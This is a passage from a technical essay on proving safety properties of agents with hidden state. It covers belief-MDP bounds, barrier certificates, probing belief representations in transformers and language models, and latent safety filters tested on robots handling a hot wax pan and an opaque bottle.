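They start from the initial belief and compute its successors, but keep only beliefs on a grid, such as those whose probabilities are multiples of 1/4. The pan's belief of 0.31 lies between 0.25 and 0.5 and equals 0.76 × 0.25 + 0.24 × 0.5, so the finite model moves to 0.25 with probability 0.76 and to 0.5 with probability 0.24. In effect, this gives the policy a little extra information about the pan, which cannot lower the highest probability it can achieve. That highest probability is a convex function of the belief, so its value at 0.31 is at most the weighted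 average of its values at 0.25 and 0.5.

The algorithm cuts off the model where exploring further would take too long and assumes the policy can see the hidden state from that point on. This assumption again can only overstate the result. A standard model checker then solves the finite MDP. If the result is at most λ, the proof is complete. Otherwise the algorithm explores more beliefs, refines the grid where the approximation is worst, and tries again.

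Bork and colleagues implemented this in Storm, an open-source model checker. Three of their benchmarks show how the bound on the highest probability changes:

| Benchmark | States | If policies could see the state | Grid of 1/4 | Grid of 1/12 | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nrp | 125 | 1 | at most 0.38 | at most 0.22 | 0.12 (exact) |
| Refuel, smaller | 208 | 0.98 | at most 0.71 | at most 0.68 | 0.67 (exact) |
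| Refuel, larger | 470 | 0.99 | at most 0.76 | out of memory | at most 0.58 |

For the smaller Refuel model, the coarse grid took less than a second and the finer one about two seconds. For the larger model, the coarse grid took about seven seconds, and refinement ran out of its 32 GB of memory within half an hour. Exploring the belief MDP directly gave a lower bound of 0.45, so the true value lies between 0.45 and 0.58.

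The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. The Crypt benchmark has about 70,000 states, but its belief MDP is finite, and Storm explored all of it in 8.5 seconds and found the exact value, 0.2. The grid method was still at 0.94 when it reached its half-hour limit.

In the 2022 paper, Bork and colleagues improve the lower bounds. The grid method doesn't work in this direction, because averaging the values at nearby beliefs overestimates the true value. They stop exploring at some beliefs and use the value of a known policy there, which the best policy must at least match. Their second technique, *belief clipping*, replaces a belief with a nearby one from a finite set and subtracts enough from the value to cover the shifted probability. An optimisation program finds the smallest shift. Their approach handled models with tens of thousands of states, and most of the lower bounds were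 less than 10% off.

The bounds swap roles when the question is whether a safe policy exists. A single policy with a failure probability of 0.03 proves that the lowest achievable failure probability is at most 0.03. The grid method gives a lower bound on that probability, which can prove that no policy is safe enough with the available observations.

### Barrier certificates on beliefs

Ahmadi and colleagues avoid listing beliefs altogether. To prove that the belief will satisfy a limit at time τ, they look for a function c(t, b) of time and belief, called a *barrier certificate*, with three properties:

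- c is negative for every possible initial belief.
- c is positive at time τ for every belief that violates the limit.
- c never increases from one step to the next, whatever the action and the observation.

If c starts below zero and never increases, it can't be positive at time τ, so the belief can't violate the limit then. To find such a function, Ahmadi and colleagues write c as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. Bayes' rule is a ratio of polynomials with a positive denominator, so multiplying by a power of the denominator turns the third property into a polynomial inequality. Because a sum of squares is never negative, a solver then looks for coefficients that let each polynomial required to be nonnegative be written as a sum of squares.

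With sensor B and a limit of 0.15 on the probability of overheating, c = b(overheated) − 0.12 is a certificate. Its value is −0.02 at the prior and stays there, because the readings don't change the belief, and it exceeds 0.03 for every belief above the limit. With sensor A there is no certificate even for one step, because a single "hot" reading raises the probability to 0.31. The better sensor makes the proof impossible, although it makes the agent safer if the agent reads it before lifting the pan. The limit should apply to the probability when the agent lifts the pan, because a "hot" reading that stops the agent is a success.

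The third property also treats every possible observation alike, however improbable, whereas Bork and colleagues' bounds weight each observation by its probability.

Ahmadi and colleagues tried related functions on a model of a website user whose interest is low, medium or high. A broadcaster can infer that interest only from the number of likes. Using polynomials of degree three for these functions, they proved that the broadcaster could never become certain that interest is high. Polynomials of degree one weren't enough to prove this.

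In a second problem, a teacher shows examples to a learner who starts with one of 16 hypotheses. A barrier certificate proved that a method called Ada-L brings the belief in the correct hypothesis to at least 0.8 within nine examples. For a greedy method, the search found no certificate for 0.8, and the best result was 0.55 after 15 examples. Failing to find a certificate of a given degree doesn't prove that the method will violate the limit, but the greedy method also did poorly in simulations. Ahmadi and colleagues report no running times, and both problems are small.

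### From the latent model to the real system

All of these methods need a POMDP with explicitly specified hidden states. If the only model is a learned world model, a verifier can prove statements about its latent, such as "the latent never enters the region that the classifier labels unsafe". A short argument shows how far such a proof applies to the real system.

Suppose the real state is unsafe at some time t. Then either the latent is in its unsafe set at time t, or the state is unsafe while the latent is judged safe. By the union bound,

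**Pr(some state is unsafe) ≤ Pr(the latent enters its unsafe set) + Σₜ Pr(state unsafe at t while the latent is judged safe)**

The first term concerns the latent that the encoder computes from real observations, but the proof covers the latent that the world model predicts. Suppose that, after every history, the model's prediction of the next latent is wrong by at most δ in the probability of any event. If the agent acts on its latent, this error adds at most δ per step to the proven bound. If the proof shows that the modelled latent enters its unsafe set with probability at most 0.001 over 100 steps, and δ = 0.0001, the first term is at most 0.001 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.011.

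No proof about the latent model bounds the second term, because the model's transitions contain no information about when the classifier is wrong. In terms of beliefs, the term at time t is the average over all histories of the probability that the state is unsafe given the history, with zero used for histories whose latent is judged unsafe. The term is zero only if every history whose latent is judged safe rules out an unsafe state.

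Now let "unsafe" mean that the agent is lifting an overheated pan, and let the latent's unsafe set contain every case in which the agent lifts the pan when the classifier forbids it. With sensor B and a classifier that always allows lifting, the latent never enters its unsafe set, so the first term is 0, which a verifier can prove without approximation. The second term is 0.1, because the pan is overheated in 10% of runs and the agent lifts it in all of them. No encoder, classifier or verifier can reduce this figure while lifting is always allowed. A classifier that allowed lifting in only half of the runs would halve it to 0.05, but only because the agent would lift fewer pans, and 10% of those it lifted would still be overheated.

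With one reading from sensor A, the agent can do better by lifting only after "cold", which reduces the second term to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the latent discards the reading and the agent lifts every time, the term is 0.1 again. A better encoder could remove this difference of 0.08, since the history contained the information needed to avoid those lifts.

The sum over time can also overstate the risk. For ten lifts of the same pan with sensor B, the sum is 1, but the probability that the classifier misses at least one unsafe state during the run is still 0.1. We can use this probability instead of the sum. Either way, we need to know how often the classifier misses an unsafe state. Without a model of the hidden state, we have to estimate this from labeled data, which is statistics rather than formal proof.

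### When refinement helps and when it doesn't

A verifier may fail to prove a limit because its abstraction is too coarse. For Crypt, the true value is 0.2 but the grid method's upper bound is 0.94, so the method couldn't show whether a limit of 0.5 holds. More computation, a finer grid or a different algorithm can settle such a case.

But the limit may also be unprovable because the observations are inadequate. Suppose the task is to reach a target with probability at least 0.9, with success probabilities taken from the smaller Refuel model. A policy that could see the state would achieve 0.98, while the best policy that relies on observations achieves only 0.67. Refining the grid cannot close this gap, because it comes from the missing observations. The coarse grid's upper bound of 0.71 was enough to prove that no policy relying on observations can reach 0.9.

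With a learned latent, the verifier typically divides the latent space into cells and computes the risk in each. If a cell's risk exceeds the limit, the verifier splits it. The original cell's risk is a weighted average of the risks in its parts, so splitting helps only if those risks differ.

Take two readings from sensor A and a limit of 0.05 on the probability of overheating. A single cell containing all histories has a risk of 0.1 and fails. Splitting it by the number of "hot" readings gives three cells:

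| Readings | Share of runs | Probability of overheating |
|---|---|---|
| Two "cold" | 58% | 0.007 |
| One of each | 32% | 0.1 |
| Two "hot" | 10% | 0.64 |

The first cell now passes, so the original abstraction was too coarse for those runs. The middle cell still fails. Splitting it into "hot" then "cold" and "cold" then "hot" gives two cells with a risk of 0.1 each. Only another reading could move some of those runs below the limit. With sensor B, every cell has a risk of 0.1, however the verifier divides the latent space.

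The failure can be hard to notice when the verifier estimates the risk from examples. Suppose there are 1,000 labeled pans with sensor B, and the verifier keeps splitting cells until each contains one pan. About 900 cells then contain only a safe example and appear to have no risk. But 10% of the new pans that fall into those cells will be overheated.

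## Measuring beliefs inside trained networks

Without a model of the hidden state, whether a safety predicate can be settled depends on what the latent contains. Training for reward favors keeping information that affects reward, and training to predict observations favors keeping information that affects later observations. Researchers have tested how far trained networks follow this pattern, mostly in environments small enough to compute the exact belief.

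### Reading a belief from a latent

The researchers choose an environment whose transition and observation probabilities they know, and train a network on it without supplying those probabilities. Then they run the network on many histories. For each history, they record the latent and compute the exact belief with Bayes' rule. Finally, they measure how well the latents predict the beliefs.

The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a regression that estimates each probability in the belief as a weighted sum of the latent's entries plus a constant. Its score, R², is the share of the variation in beliefs that the estimates account for. A score of 1 means the estimates are exact, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average belief. Mutual information between the latent and the belief also captures nonlinear relationships, but it is harder to estimate.

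Latents can have thousands of entries, so a regression fitted to a thousand examples can match any target perfectly. Researchers therefore score the probe on examples they didn't use to fit it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) adds a check that shuffles the beliefs among the training examples before fitting. If a probe fitted this way still scored well on unshuffled examples, a high score would not be evidence that the latent tracks the belief.

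### Agents trained for reward

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five types of recurrent network to estimate the expected future reward of each action after a given history. In one environment, the T-Maze, an agent sees at the start whether a treasure lies up or down. It then walks along a corridor of length 50 and must turn toward the treasure at the end.

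A good agent in this maze visits 102 states equally often, and its belief always identifies the current one. A latent that encoded the whole belief would therefore have log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits of mutual information with it. The best networks reached an estimated 6.5 bits, and no network below 5 bits achieved the maximum reward. In a noisy version, where the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time, the best policies had at least 4.5 bits.

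A total in bits can hide the loss of a crucial variable. In the T-Maze, the position accounts for log₂ 51 = 5.67 of the 6.67 bits, and the side of the treasure accounts for the remaining 1. A latent could therefore share 5.67 bits with the belief and contain nothing about where the treasure is. The agent's reward would expose this loss, but nothing would expose the loss of a bit that concerned safety and had no effect on reward.

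Lambrechts and colleagues also added as many as four variables that drift at random and don't affect reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the latent's mutual information with the belief about the maze rose, while its mutual information with the belief about the added variables fell. The same happened in an environment where the agent climbs a mountain and sees only a noisy measure of its altitude.

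But with four irrelevant variables added to the T-Maze, the latent still shared more bits with the belief about those variables than with the belief about the maze, because the variables vary so much. So if the reward ignores φ, as it did for the trolley beside the stairwell, training tends to push φ out of the latent, but some information about it may remain. An engineer can't know whether any remains without measuring it.

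These measurements apply to the histories the trained agent produces. When Lambrechts and colleagues made the agent act more randomly, the mutual information was lower, though it still rose during training. This matters for safety because accidents often follow unusual histories.

### Networks trained to predict the next token

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, only to predict the next token. They generated the training data with *hidden Markov models*, in which a hidden state changes at random and emits a token at each step. These models are like POMDPs without actions.

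One of these processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the exact beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal there. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer, and the probe's estimates reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs, the estimates collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

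For Mess3, the network could be storing next-token probabilities instead of beliefs, because the two are closely related. They differ more clearly in another process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Once an observer has synchronised with this cycle and seen the first bit, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the observer still needs the first bit to predict the third.

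The transformer kept such distinctions. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of beliefs in the network's representation with the distances between the exact beliefs and found an R² of 0.95. When they used distances between next-token probabilities instead of exact beliefs, R² was only 0.31. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks also represent beliefs linearly.

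Shai and colleagues argue that a network trained to predict the next token keeps information about later tokens because that information will eventually affect some next-token prediction, and a network that had discarded it would then do worse. This gives no reason to keep a variable that never affects a later token, such as the pan's condition once sensor B has replaced sensor A.

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, and Shai and colleagues expect transformers to learn beliefs over the states of a minimal one. The data alone don't show what each state means, so the researchers have to supply the exact beliefs when they fit the probe.

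### When a probe fails

For the process with the two random bits, probes failed on every individual layer of the transformer, but a probe on all layers together succeeded. Someone who tested only the last layer would have wrongly concluded that the network didn't represent the belief. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing the belief linearly.

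A linear probe can score poorly on a very simple latent even when the latent has lost no information. Suppose sensor A gives two readings and the latent is the number of "hot" readings minus the number of "cold" ones, which keeps all the information the readings carry about the pan. Its values −2, 0 and 2 correspond to probabilities of overheating of 0.007, 0.1 and 0.64. These three points don't lie on a straight line, so the best linear probe for the probability has an R² of only 0.76. A linear probe for the log odds would score 1, because the log odds rise by the same amount from each value to the next.

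### Beliefs in large language models

Shai and colleagues studied tiny transformers, each trained on a single process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary language models form beliefs about a process first encountered in a prompt. They gave six open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best-layer R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled and random beliefs gave extremely low scores.

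A high R² still overstates how much the models have learned about the process. Balcells and colleagues also tested sequences in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the one before. For these sequences, they computed the belief about the hidden state that the full process would imply given the last few letters. Probes recovered this belief with surprisingly high scores for three of the four families of processes. Activations carry a lot of information about recent letters in any case, and a probe can reconstruct much of a belief from that information. The real sequences scored higher for most processes, which is the evidence that the activations carry more than information about recent letters.

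Balcells and colleagues tested whether the models use the belief by changing it. They replaced the activations at the last ten positions with those that a regression assigned to a different belief. The model's predictions then matched the inserted belief better than the original one, most clearly for changes in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief didn't move predictions towards the target. However, the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the part of the belief that determines them could account for the whole effect. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

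The models also seem to use less information than their activations contain. For the largest model tested, Qwen3.5-9B, the final predictions were typically about as accurate as predictions based only on the last three to five letters. Predictions extracted from intermediate layers were usually better. A safety monitor attached to the activations might therefore detect a danger that the model's output doesn't reflect.

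### World models that carry several possibilities

A robot that plans ahead needs a latent that stays useful when no new observations arrive. If the history is consistent with two hidden conditions, a prediction that averages them may describe neither. Several designs are meant to keep the possibilities separate. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) splits the latent into an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, and *EpicWorldModel* (2026) learns a probability distribution over future latents. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) carries several sampled latents forward, which improved performance in a game where an agent evades predators that switch strategies at random. However, two latents were enough in that game, and the agent could see the whole game state.

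The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the latent distribution in a common type of world model as the agent's belief about the current latent state. This describes the model's design, not a measurement of a trained network. The distribution is over variables learned in training, which may not include a physical quantity such as temperature.

Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, ran tests with a hidden variable. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a world model that learns by predicting future latents instead of future images. In UWM-JEPA the latent is a density matrix, an object from quantum mechanics whose eigenvalues are nonnegative and add up to 1, like the probabilities in a belief. Each prediction step changes the matrix ρ to UρU†, where U is a learned unitary matrix. This leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so the uncertainty in the full matrix stays the same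 however many steps the model predicts.

One task was to predict whether a hidden velocity would be positive five steps later, given the actions but not the observation at that step. UWM-JEPA was right 77% of the time, and 64% when the researchers gave it the wrong actions. A standard recurrent network (an LSTM) with as many trainable parameters made the same prediction in all 500 test cases and was right 53% of the time.

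In a separate test, linear probes read the hidden velocity from latents that had just received observations. They scored 0.90 for UWM-JEPA and 0.89 for the LSTM, so both latents contained the velocity. When the models had to predict without observations, R² for UWM-JEPA's predicted latent was 0.02 lower after one step and 0.07 lower after three than for a latent that had received the observations. The LSTM's drops were 0.41 and 0.68. At five steps, the horizon on which both had trained, the LSTM did better, with a drop of 0.01 compared with 0.09 for UWM-JEPA. At twenty steps, neither prediction was useful.

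A world model can therefore score well on a probe of its current latent and still lose the same variable one step into a plan. A model that keeps its uncertainty constant can also have the wrong amount of it. For example, the predicted probability that the worn cable has snapped should rise with every step. UWM-JEPA can allow for this to some extent, because its readout uses only part of the matrix and the uncertainty in that part can change. Radha and Goktas say they did not test whether the latent matches the true probabilities of the hidden states.

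The training also needed a simulator that could replay the hidden state under different actions. When the model trained only on what had actually happened, it learned to ignore the actions almost completely.

### How compression removes information

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) holds that a good latent keeps exactly what matters for decisions and discards irrelevant visual detail. Huang (2026), in *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, uses a small example to show the effect of slightly too much pressure to discard. In a sequence of bits, the next bit depends on the last two, but the encoder receives the last three, so one is redundant.

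Huang scores each latent by its prediction loss plus β times the information it keeps about the history, and lower is better. There are eight possible histories and 4,140 ways to group them, so he checks every grouping. The amounts below are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Latent | Information kept about the history | Information about the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| Last three bits | 1.736 | 0.2807 |
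| Last two bits | 1.338 | 0.2807 |
| Last bit only | 0.679 | 0.0192 |

For every positive β he tested up to 0.014, the best latent is the last two bits. It omits the redundant bit without losing any information about the next bit. At β = 0.015, the best latent has two values, and its information about the next bit falls to 0.2711.

A latent with two values can keep at most 0.693 nats about the history, at least 0.645 fewer than the last two bits keep. At β = 0.015, this reduction improves the score by at least 0.0097, slightly more than the 0.0096 lost in prediction, which explains the switch.

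This result comes from exact calculation, not from a trained network, and it concerns the next bit rather than a safety predicate. A loss of 0.0096 nats is only about 3% of the predictive information, but it could include everything a latent encoded about a one-in-a-thousand hazard. Knowing for certain whether such a hazard is present provides only 0.0079 nats on average.

Huang proposes testing for excessive compression by giving the predictor the previous latent as well as the current one. If its predictions improve, the current latent has lost useful information. One could adapt this test to safety by training one classifier to predict φ from the latent alone and another to predict it from the latent and the history. If both classifiers are as good as their inputs allow, the difference in their expected log loss is the compression loss I(φ;h|z).

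### Exact beliefs that leave the state open

In another of Huang's experiments, a system occasionally switches between two hidden states whose observations overlap. Huang computes the exact probabilities instead of training a network. In the hardest setting, an observer can identify the correct state 67% of the time from the latest observation alone and 84% of the time from the whole history.

If one of the two states is unsafe, the log losses split the uncertainty about φ into two parts. About 0.53 bits remain even given the whole history and are irreducible. Keeping only the latest observation adds a compression loss of about 0.34 bits. A network with a perfect belief would remove the compression loss but would still be wrong about the state 16% of the time.

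Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, made a similar comparison with a trained transformer. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. The active direction, which is the hidden state, switched to a neighbouring one about every 20 tokens. He then trained a small transformer on the text alone and computed the exact belief of an observer who knows the writing model and the switching rule.

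The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. A transformer trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score doesn't depend on having learned the ring. The probe named the active direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the exact belief. Of the probe's 42.3% error rate, 18.5 percentage points come from the transformer or the probe and might shrink with better training or a better probe. The other 23.8 points would remain for any reader of the text.

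## Robot experiments with hidden temperature and hidden contents

A robot can cause damage when it acts on a latent that lacks a safety-relevant variable. A *latent safety filter* is a program that uses only a world model's latent to check each action a robot is about to take, and replaces the action if it would lead to danger. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced these filters in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, for failures such as spilling the contents of a bag. Spilling is hard to describe with an equation, but a person can tell from a picture whether it has happened.

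### How a latent safety filter works

1. An encoder combines the latest camera image with what the model has kept from earlier ones to give the latent z.
2. A dynamics model f predicts the next latent for any action, so the program can simulate several steps ahead without new images.
3. A failure classifier gives each latent a score ℓ(z), which should be negative if the state is unsafe.
4. The safety value V(z) is the lowest score the robot would reach from z if it took the safest action at every step.
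5. The filter predicts the latent z′ that would follow the robot's intended action. If V(z′) is above a small threshold ε, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the robot takes the fallback action, which is the safest one available.

The safety value satisfies the equation

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a))}

The worst score from now on is either the present one or the worst one still to come under the best action. If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable according to the model. (In practice, a reinforcement learning algorithm solves the equation approximately, with a discount factor just below 1 and an average over the possible next latents.)

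Suppose a robot holds a pan over a hotplate, ε is 0.3 and the current score is 0.9. Holding the pan there for one more step lowers the score to 0.5. If the robot then lifts the pan, the score dips to 0.4 before it recovers. The value after holding is therefore 0.4, which is above ε, so the filter permits holding. One step later, holding again would lead to a latent with a value of 0.1, so the filter lifts the pan.

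The value and the fallback action both come from the classifier's scores. If those scores don't vary with temperature, the filter can keep the pan from overheating only by chance.

In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) state the assumption this design needs, that the current observation alone shows whether the system has failed. The assumption is reasonable for a bag because spilled contents are visible on the table. Their filter makes the smallest change to the robot's action that keeps the safety value from falling too fast, instead of replacing the action. On a real robot arm, this raised the rate of lifting the bag without a spill from 38% to 80%.

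The same assumption matters even more if the user can choose the constraint. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a failure with a picture, and the filter then avoids latents that are too similar to the picture's latent. If a hot pan and a cool one look the same, no colour picture can specify "overheated".

### A vehicle that stays on the hot plate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy deliberately broke this assumption in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (October 2025). Their revised version, now titled *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, adds a second robot task, with an opaque bottle, and distinguishes estimation gaps from prediction gaps.

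The October version starts with a simulated vehicle that heats up on a circular hot plate and cools down elsewhere. It is unsafe once its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its brightness in infrared images always shows its heat, but colour images show burns only after it has left the plate. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, using 4,000 random trajectories.

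They then placed a cool, stationary vehicle on the plate. With both kinds of images, the filter drove it off before it overheated. With colour images only, the filter kept it there and it overheated. In colour images, a burnt vehicle on the plate looks like a cool one, so the classifier could detect overheating only after a vehicle had left. The lowest scores therefore came after leaving the plate, and the safety value was higher for staying.

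The colour-only filter stayed on the plate because its world model and classifier had not captured the link between position and heat, although the colour images and labels contained evidence of it. The vehicle's starting heat was random, so colour images couldn't determine its exact level, but they did show the vehicle's position. Heat can only rise on the plate, so leaving is the best action whatever the current heat is. An agent with the exact belief would have left, so missing observations alone don't explain why the filter stayed.

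### Wax over a hotplate

In the physical experiment, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must keep the wax from overheating. The task has an estimation gap because a colour camera may show that some wax has melted but not how hot it is. An operator recorded 180 runs in which the arm moved only up and down, and Kim and colleagues trained on 140 of them.

A program labelled each frame from the infrared image, marking it unsafe if the wax's average brightness exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The October version equates this threshold with 77°C, which is above the 57–72°C range it gives for the camera's readings. The revised version gives the limit as 72°C.

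In the trials, the robot's ordinary controller gripped the pan and held it still over the hotplate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter intervened. Kim and colleagues compared three filters in 20 trials each:

| Images in training | Images in use | Trials in which the filter lifted the pan | When it intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | At widely varying temperatures |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 100% | Just below the limit |
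| Colour and infrared | Colour | 100% | Earlier, at more variable temperatures |

With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the first filter's lift rate runs from 4% to 39%. The same method gives a lower bound of about 80% for 20 lifts in 20 trials. The difference between the first filter and the other two is still far too large to be due to chance.

The lift rate is an incomplete measure of safety. A filter that lifted the pan immediately in every trial would score 100% without using any sensor. A trial also ended as soon as the learned classifier gave a negative score, whether or not the wax had overheated. The timing of the interventions is therefore better evidence that the second filter responds to temperature.

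Kim and colleagues also report only the best-performing saved version of each filter. They trained for 600,000 iterations and saved a version every 40,000, so they had about 15 to choose from. Reporting only the best probably makes all three filters look better than they are, and it makes the colour-only result more striking, because 15% was that filter's best result.

### Why the colour-only filter didn't lift

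Kim and colleagues tested the classifiers in two ways on held-out runs. First they gave each world model five frames and had its classifier judge the present state. Then they had the model predict 16 further steps from the actions alone, which is about five seconds of real time, and compared the predicted labels with the true ones. The error rates below follow from their results:

| World model | Failures missed, present state | False alarms, present state | Failures missed, predictions | False alarms, predictions |
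|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0% | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| Colour and infrared | 1% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Colour, with infrared in training | 0% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

"Failures missed" is the share of unsafe frames judged safe, and "false alarms" is the share of safe frames judged unsafe. (For the third model's predictions, the published table has the two kinds of error the other way round. That would make 16% of the frames unsafe, while every other wax result has about 10%, so the table probably swaps them.)

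All three models missed about a fifth of future failures. The colour-only model stood out for its false alarms, one of which explains the result. When Kim and colleagues gave it the actions for lifting the pan, it predicted the movement correctly but classified the outcome as a failure. The safety value then penalised lifting, the action that would have prevented the overheating.

The classifier's training objective makes false alarms more likely. It averages the errors on safe and unsafe examples separately, then adds the two averages, so the rarer unsafe examples count as much as the common safe ones. The best classifier under this objective gives a latent a negative score whenever that latent is more common among unsafe examples than among safe ones, which happens when the latent's probability of being unsafe exceeds the share of unsafe examples in the training data.

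In the pan example, sensor A reads "hot" for 80% of overheated pans and 20% of the others. The best classifier would label a "hot" reading "unsafe", although the probability of overheating is only 0.31. With sensor B, each reading is equally common in both groups, and a range of positive and negative scores gives the same training loss, so the data don't determine even the score's sign. A classifier trained this way can give a confident answer without indicating how likely a failure is.

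### What the information score measures

Kim and colleagues wanted to know in advance which sensors would lead to a bad filter, so they estimated how much an image reveals about the safety label. They froze the part of the world model that processes single images and trained a linear probe on its output to give the probability of "unsafe". They calibrated those probabilities on separate data, measured the probe's log loss on further images, and computed

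(H(φ) − log loss) / H(φ)

A score of 1 means that the image determines the label, and 0 means that the probe found no information about it. The score was 0.221 for colour images of the wax, 0.801 for infrared images and 0.853 for both together. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe images, was 0.870 for colour and 0.969 for infrared. Accuracy alone might therefore make colour look nearly good enough.

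The score is a lower bound on the true share of information, because a probe's expected log loss is never below H(φ|o), where o is the image. The bound can be loose. The labels came from the infrared images, so the true score for infrared is 1, but the probe missed a fifth of the information. The true score for colour images may therefore also be higher than 0.221. The test data came from only four runs, which adds sampling error. In the vehicle simulation, adding colour to infrared lowered the score from 0.909 to 0.903, although an extra image can't remove information.

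We also can't infer much about the irreducible uncertainty H(φ|h) from a low score, because the score is based on a single image, and the history may contain information that the image lacks. For example, finding the cart's velocity takes two position readings. A high score, though, would show that the observations are good enough.

### Training with infrared, running on colour

The third filter received only colour images, but during training its world model also had to reconstruct the infrared image. Each infrared image has about 50,000 pixels, so reconstructing it gives far more detailed feedback than a "safe" or "unsafe" label. The model could learn how temperature tends to change when the pan sits on the hotplate or is lifted off it, and later use that without the infrared camera.

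Its information score was only 0.15. The 0.221 for colour images came from the model that used both cameras, and Kim and colleagues noticed no significant difference when they used the colour-only model instead. Yet the infrared-supervised model had an F1 score of 0.943 for the 16-step predictions, compared with 0.899 for the colour-only model. F1 combines the share of "safe" verdicts that are correct with the share of safe frames that receive a "safe" verdict.

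An F1 of 0.943 is easier to reach than it seems, because about 90% of the frames were safe. A classifier that always answered "safe" would score about 0.946, slightly more than the infrared-supervised model and clearly more than the colour-only one. It would miss every failure, though, while the infrared-supervised model caught about four fifths of them.

The two scores also measure different things. The 0.15 is for one image, while the predictions start from five images and use the actions. We can compare them roughly by calculating how much the models' "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts reduce the entropy of the label, which is 0.475 bits for the wax frames. After five frames, the infrared-supervised model's verdicts on the present state remove about 63% of that entropy, and the colour-only model's remove about 52%. For the 16-step predictions, they remove 39% and 27%. So both models' verdicts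 carried more information about safety than the probes had found in a single image.

It is unclear how much of the difference came from the history. The models processed three frames per second, so five frames cover less than two seconds, a short time for heating wax. Some of the difference may come from the classifier, which Kim and colleagues trained together with the whole world model, while the probe was linear and its encoder stayed frozen.

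Missing information can't explain the difference in lift rates. The first and third filters used the same camera, so they had the same information when running, but one lifted the pan in 15% of trials and the other in all of them. The colour-only filter's failure to lift came from poor learning, and better training removed it.

Even with infrared supervision, the filter intervened early and at variable temperatures. This would be expected if colour images left real uncertainty about the temperature, but it doesn't prove that they do, because a better encoder might extract more from them. For example, if the hotplate heats the wax at a known rate, a model could estimate the temperature by tracking how long the pan had been on the hotplate.

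The filter's fallback action is lifting, which cools the wax at every temperature, so the filter needs the temperature only to decide when to lift. A hidden variable is therefore less dangerous if one action is safe whatever the variable's value, since a filter can then take that action early and interrupt the work rather than risk an accident.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

The rice task in the revised paper has a prediction gap. A robot handles an opaque bottle that may contain rice, and must not spill any. A spill is easy to see once it happens, but the colour camera can't show beforehand whether the bottle contains rice. A better sensor can help here, unlike in the worn cable example, because the contents largely determine what happens when the robot pours. One of the two world models used only colour images, and the other also used touch, which can presumably detect the extra weight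 of a full bottle. The data consisted of 650 trajectories.

The robot's controller proposes actions in chunks, short sequences that it carries out as a unit, and the world model predicts the probability that each chunk will lead to a failure. The colour-only model predicted a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the chunks that led to a spill.

A model that gave low probabilities to spills that happened isn't necessarily overconfident. With sensor B, the correct belief assigns overheating a probability of only 0.1 even when the pan is overheated. If fewer than 20% of all chunks spilled, a perfect model with no information about the contents would have given every spill a probability below 0.2. To show overconfidence, one would need to find that among all chunks with a predicted spill probability of, say, 0.1, clearly more than 10% spilled.

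The closed-loop trials are more informative. Calibration uses held-out examples to set the cutoff for the predicted failure probability. After it, the filters poured at these rates:

| World model | Poured from filled bottles | Poured from empty bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

The two models are equally safe if we count only filled bottles, but the colour-only model achieved this by refusing to pour from almost every bottle, full or empty. The difference between 14% and 18% is so small that it would take more than a thousand trials with each kind of bottle to distinguish it reliably from chance. If half the bottles are full, learning whether the colour-only robot poured provides about 0.002 bits of information about the contents, compared with 0.17 bits for the robot with touch.

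Calibration, like changing the limit λ for the pan, can make a filter more or less cautious, but without information about the contents it can't make the filter allow pouring from empty bottles and block pouring from full ones. Even with touch, the robot refused to pour from 40% of the empty bottles and poured from 14% of the full ones, so uncertainty or learning errors remained.

### Filters that flag unfamiliar inputs

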